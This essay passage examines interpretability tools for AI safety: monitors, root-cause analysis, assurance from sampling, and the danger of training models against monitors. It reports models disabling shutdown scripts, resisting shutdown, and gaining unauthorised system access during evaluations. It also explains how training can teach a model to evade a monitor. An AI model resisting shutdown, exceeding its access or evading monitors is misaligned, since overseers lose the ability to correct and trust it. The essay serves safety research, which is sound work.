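| Monitoring | Activation, on the inputs the model will meet | A classifier trained on labelled examples | False alarms are visible, but missed cases usually are not |
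| Finding a root cause | Effect in the case at hand, and enough of the mechanism to exclude rival causes | Changing the prompt or the training data | The problem returns after the fix |
| Assurance about untested situations | Mechanism | Limits on the damage the model can do | Perhaps only after the harm |

### Hypotheses and checked steering

Testing a wrong hypothesis wastes only the time the test takes, so a summary that suggests hypotheses can be wrong fairly often and still be worth reading. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, applies similar reasoning to the whole field. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer complete networks, but progress disappointed them. They now judge work by results on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet, such as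 controlling much more capable models.

By this standard, SAEs proved more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for studying a concept chosen in advance. The team thinks it lost time in 2024 by using reconstruction error to measure its progress on SAEs, because nobody could tell from a given error how well an SAE would serve any particular use.

The team's main example of useful steering is Anthropic's use of a difference vector to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Measured misalignment rose from 0% to roughly 8%, although the researchers had a very incomplete account of the model's internals. This increase shows that the vector changes behaviour in tests. To conclude that the model would misbehave with real users, researchers must also rule out that the vector itself promoted misbehaviour, which requires a claim about the mechanism. A footnote to *A Pragmatic Vision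 for Interpretability* calls this an important confounder to check, though the team doubts that it explains the result.

### Monitoring

A monitor only has to warn, so it can be useful even if the quantity it measures does not cause the behaviour. But the match in activation has to hold on inputs the monitor's designers never saw.

A more readable monitor will not necessarily work better on unfamiliar inputs. Google DeepMind predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE features would generalise better because people could interpret them, but this was largely false. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested monitors made from a model's own neurons, which they chose by what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. These monitors detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers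 trained on labelled examples. When labelled examples exist, training a classifier on them is often better than using summaries to build a monitor.

Reviewers soon notice a monitor's false alarms, but they never see the harmful actions it missed. Suppose 100 of a million actions are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, and it misses ten harmful actions. In a companion piece to its *Pragmatic Vision*, Google DeepMind suggests using probes as a first layer that takes little compute, followed by a more intensive investigation of whatever they flag. This removes false alarms but does not recover the missed cases.

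A developer can estimate how many cases a monitor misses by planting known ones, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the planted cases represent the real ones. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly tells itself to lie. It would score very well on a benchmark full of such cases but miss a model that deceives without telling itself to.

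Monitoring is a large part of why Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction. The team had long worked towards a complete account of models' mechanisms, but Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that it now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Developers have relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

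Anthropic is therefore starting to base production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which fits the high rate of confabulation in NLA descriptions. A description can prompt a closer look, but a reassuring description is not a good reason to skip one.

### Finding a root cause

If a model inserts a security flaw into important code, its developer needs to know whether the model was pursuing a hidden aim or was confused, because the two call for very different responses. Google DeepMind thinks interpretability suits this work because an investigator needs evidence about only one hypothesis in one incident. It says interpretability is good at finding the main factors behind a behaviour but weak at explaining it completely or precisely.

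Investigators sometimes don't need to examine the model's internals at all. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a command-line terminal. After learning that it would be shut down before it could finish, the model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested a conflict between finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

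They concluded that Gemini was simply confused. The experiment shows that the unclear priority was necessary for the resistance on those prompts, which is a match in effect. But a model that preferred to keep running unless someone clearly forbade it might also have complied after the prompt was edited. The edit alone cannot distinguish these explanations, though the chain of thought supports confusion. Confusion also doesn't explain every model's behaviour, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

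A name for a pattern of behaviour can also be mistaken for a root cause. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These descriptions of the models help investigators recognise the same pattern elsewhere, but they don't explain why the models behave this way. Anthropic accepts that lasting progress also requires understanding how misalignment arises.

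### Assurance about untested situations

The argument for requiring a summary to match the mechanism is that testing results can replace a match only in the cases tested. A steering vector may work on a thousand prompts and fail on a new kind of prompt, and nobody can tell from those successes which kind that will be.

Taken literally, this argument is too strong, because random sampling supports conclusions about prompts that nobody tried. If 1% of conversations of some kind went wrong, the chance of finding no failure in 300 random ones would be

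0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

So a developer who finds no failures can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. The argument should therefore refer to the kinds of situation sampled, not to individual prompts.

With that correction, it still covers the cases that worry developers most. Some failures are too rare to find by sampling. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million conversations without a failure. Other failures occur only in situations that differ from the sample. If a model behaves well because it recognises tests, a larger sample of test conversations won't show how it behaves outside them.

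Developers use unlearning methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and often judge success by its lower score on a test of that knowledge. That score can mislead. When Shone and Dunlap examined models that had been through cybersecurity unlearning, most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. The models did score lower, but this gave little assurance that a determined user couldn't recover the knowledge.

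Defenders of outcome testing can reply that accounts of a mechanism also rest on limited data. Researchers test these accounts with swaps on a chosen set of prompts, and even one that has passed every swap so far can fail on other inputs, just as a steering vector can. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps fitted the training names and failed on new ones. The "refusal" feature that Lee and colleagues describe did not carry over from chats to web text.

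This is a fair description of most existing accounts of language models, but not of accounts that can be derived from a network's structure. In the three-unit network, the output is always the larger of h2 and h3, so we know that holding both at 0 will make the output 0 on every text, including texts nobody has tried. A thousand successful tests with only h2 held at 0 would not justify the same confidence, because those texts might not have included any about dogs.

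Even with this account, we cannot tell which unfamiliar texts will activate h2 and h3, so we still need data to predict the output when we leave the units alone.

Nobody can yet derive such an account for a large language model. Google DeepMind's list of obstacles includes SAE errors that show no sign of disappearing and networks that compensate for whatever an experimenter removes. A partial account can still show where to test next. Someone who suspects that h2 has a backup knows to remove other units along with it. Successful tests alone would give them no reason to do so.

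Until better accounts exist, looking inside a model can provide evidence of a fault more easily than evidence that there is none. Nanda, whom Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes, is optimistic about using interpretability to "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". How little depends on how often the method finds faults that are there. Suppose that 10% of models like the one under audit have a hidden fault, and that the method finds it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. (AI agents with an NLA solved the auditing game at about that rate.) If the method finds nothing, the chance of a fault is still

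(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 8.6%

A negative result from a method that finds 95% of faults would bring the chance that a fault is present down to about 0.6%, so such a result can be reassuring in principle. But researchers can measure the detection rate only on faults they know about, most of which they planted themselves.

Developers instead combine several weaker kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. It bases this on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the training process and an alignment assessment. The *Risk Report* argues separately that monitoring and restrictions would probably limit the harm if a model were misaligned. Its main claims do not include anyone having a complete account of the mechanism. One limitation it lists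 is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken the assessment but not the restrictions.

### Training against the summary

Any match can disappear if developers train the model on the summary. Suppose they penalise a model whenever a monitor for some unwanted behaviour responds. Training then makes this quantity small:

L = L(task) + μ·m

where L(task) measures how badly the model does its task, m is the monitor's reading and μ sets the size of the penalty. The model can lower m by giving up the behaviour or by changing whatever the monitor reads.

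If the unwanted behaviour in the three-unit network is writing about dogs, and the task happens to reward it, the result depends on which units the monitor reads.

| The monitor reads | Easiest way to lower the penalty | Output on dog text afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | Switch off h1 | 1 |
| h2 | Switch off h2 | 1 |
| h2 and h3 | Switch off both | 0 |

Before training, h1 detected dog text perfectly, but afterwards it detects nothing, and the network still writes about dogs as before. A monitor that reads h2 fails in the same way because h3 takes over. Only the monitor that covers the whole mechanism forces a change in behaviour, and perhaps only temporarily, because further training could build a fourth unit that it does not read. Matching the mechanism therefore makes evasion harder to learn, but not impossible.

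Google DeepMind similarly expects enough training pressure to break every method that uses a model's internals to shape what it learns. It is most hopeful about using gentle pressure to move a model from one solution to another that is almost as easy to learn. In one such method, researchers remove the directions for an unwanted concept during fine-tuning so that the model learns a solution that does not depend on the concept.

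Developers can train against a summary without ever putting it in the formula. Suppose they retrain a faulty model whenever the monitor responds, and each attempt has a 20% chance of removing the fault and a 10% chance of merely hiding it from the monitor. If they continue until the monitor is quiet, the chance that the fault is still there is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 33%

More attempts do not improve this figure. A separate monitor whose readings never influence training would be a better final check.

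### Are accounts of the mechanism closer than they seemed?

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire think the pessimism about complete accounts is based on a mistake. Many researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons are understandable, so researchers could study a network's own parts instead of a substitute's. Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

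Many neurons that seem to mix concepts may have started with one concept and spread to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the texts that activate the finished neuron could easily think it detected two unrelated things. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the essay's percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

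Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. On each run, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert modules (the parts it uses selectively for different inputs), and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a language model used them to judge whether a neuron would be active on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron, but only where the neuron was strongly active.

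The second test is more informative because it measures an effect, whereas random text contains few of the near misses that reveal flaws in a label like "the word stop". The small rise in loss is an average over ordinary text, so the model could completely lose a rare behaviour, possibly the one an auditor is looking for, with little effect on that average. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

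*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, supports part of the Goodfire view. It examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its activations suggest two unrelated jobs, but its effect is to add the word "John", which its automatic label does not mention. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

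They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of them related to the fact. Understandable neurons are therefore only a first step towards explaining the mechanism. Someone who wants to guarantee that a model cannot use a fact still has to find every route to it, as with h2 and h3. The neurons are already useful for less demanding work. In the second part of the study, steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

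The main objection to the Goodfire results concerns the texts they are based on. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts what happens in new situations, and wants the descriptions tested on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. A simple first test is whether a neuron's description predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Until someone runs such tests, the descriptions give developers little assurance about the situations where they most need it.

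### Credit for understanding

Judging tools by results carries its own risk, because people may mistake a good result for an understanding of the model. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog essay, makes this criticism of Google DeepMind's approach. The essay distinguishes learning something true about a model from improving a chosen measure, and predicts that the second goal will displace the first because an improved measure is easier to recognise as progress. Its main example is the NLA. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description, so a helpful description may add nothing to understanding, and a false one could mislead a monitor.

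The auditing game with the hidden objective gives this criticism some support. Google DeepMind cites the game as a proxy task that is fundamentally about understanding what goes on inside a model. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes in a footnote that some solutions amounted to a fancy semantic search, and that it is highly unclear whether they would work on a real case.

The essay is less convincing when it suggests that NLAs may also fail as practical tools. AI agents solved the auditing game more often with an NLA than without one, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to corroborate NLA findings about Claude Opus 4.6. Those checks justify acting on particular findings, but they don't show that the descriptions match the mechanism.

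Google DeepMind says a proxy task can test understanding directly by requiring researchers to predict the result of an experiment before they run it. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing that direction should make a model comply with harmful requests. But a correct prediction of this kind establishes only a match in effect. To reward a match in mechanism, a task would need experiments for which the rival accounts predict different results.

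In a comment below the post, a reader objects that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use, and asks how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be good for. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It would also welcome a complete reverse-engineering method that demonstrably worked on important tasks. The disagreement is partly about timing, because the team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and a full account of the mechanism might take longer to produce any practical benefit.
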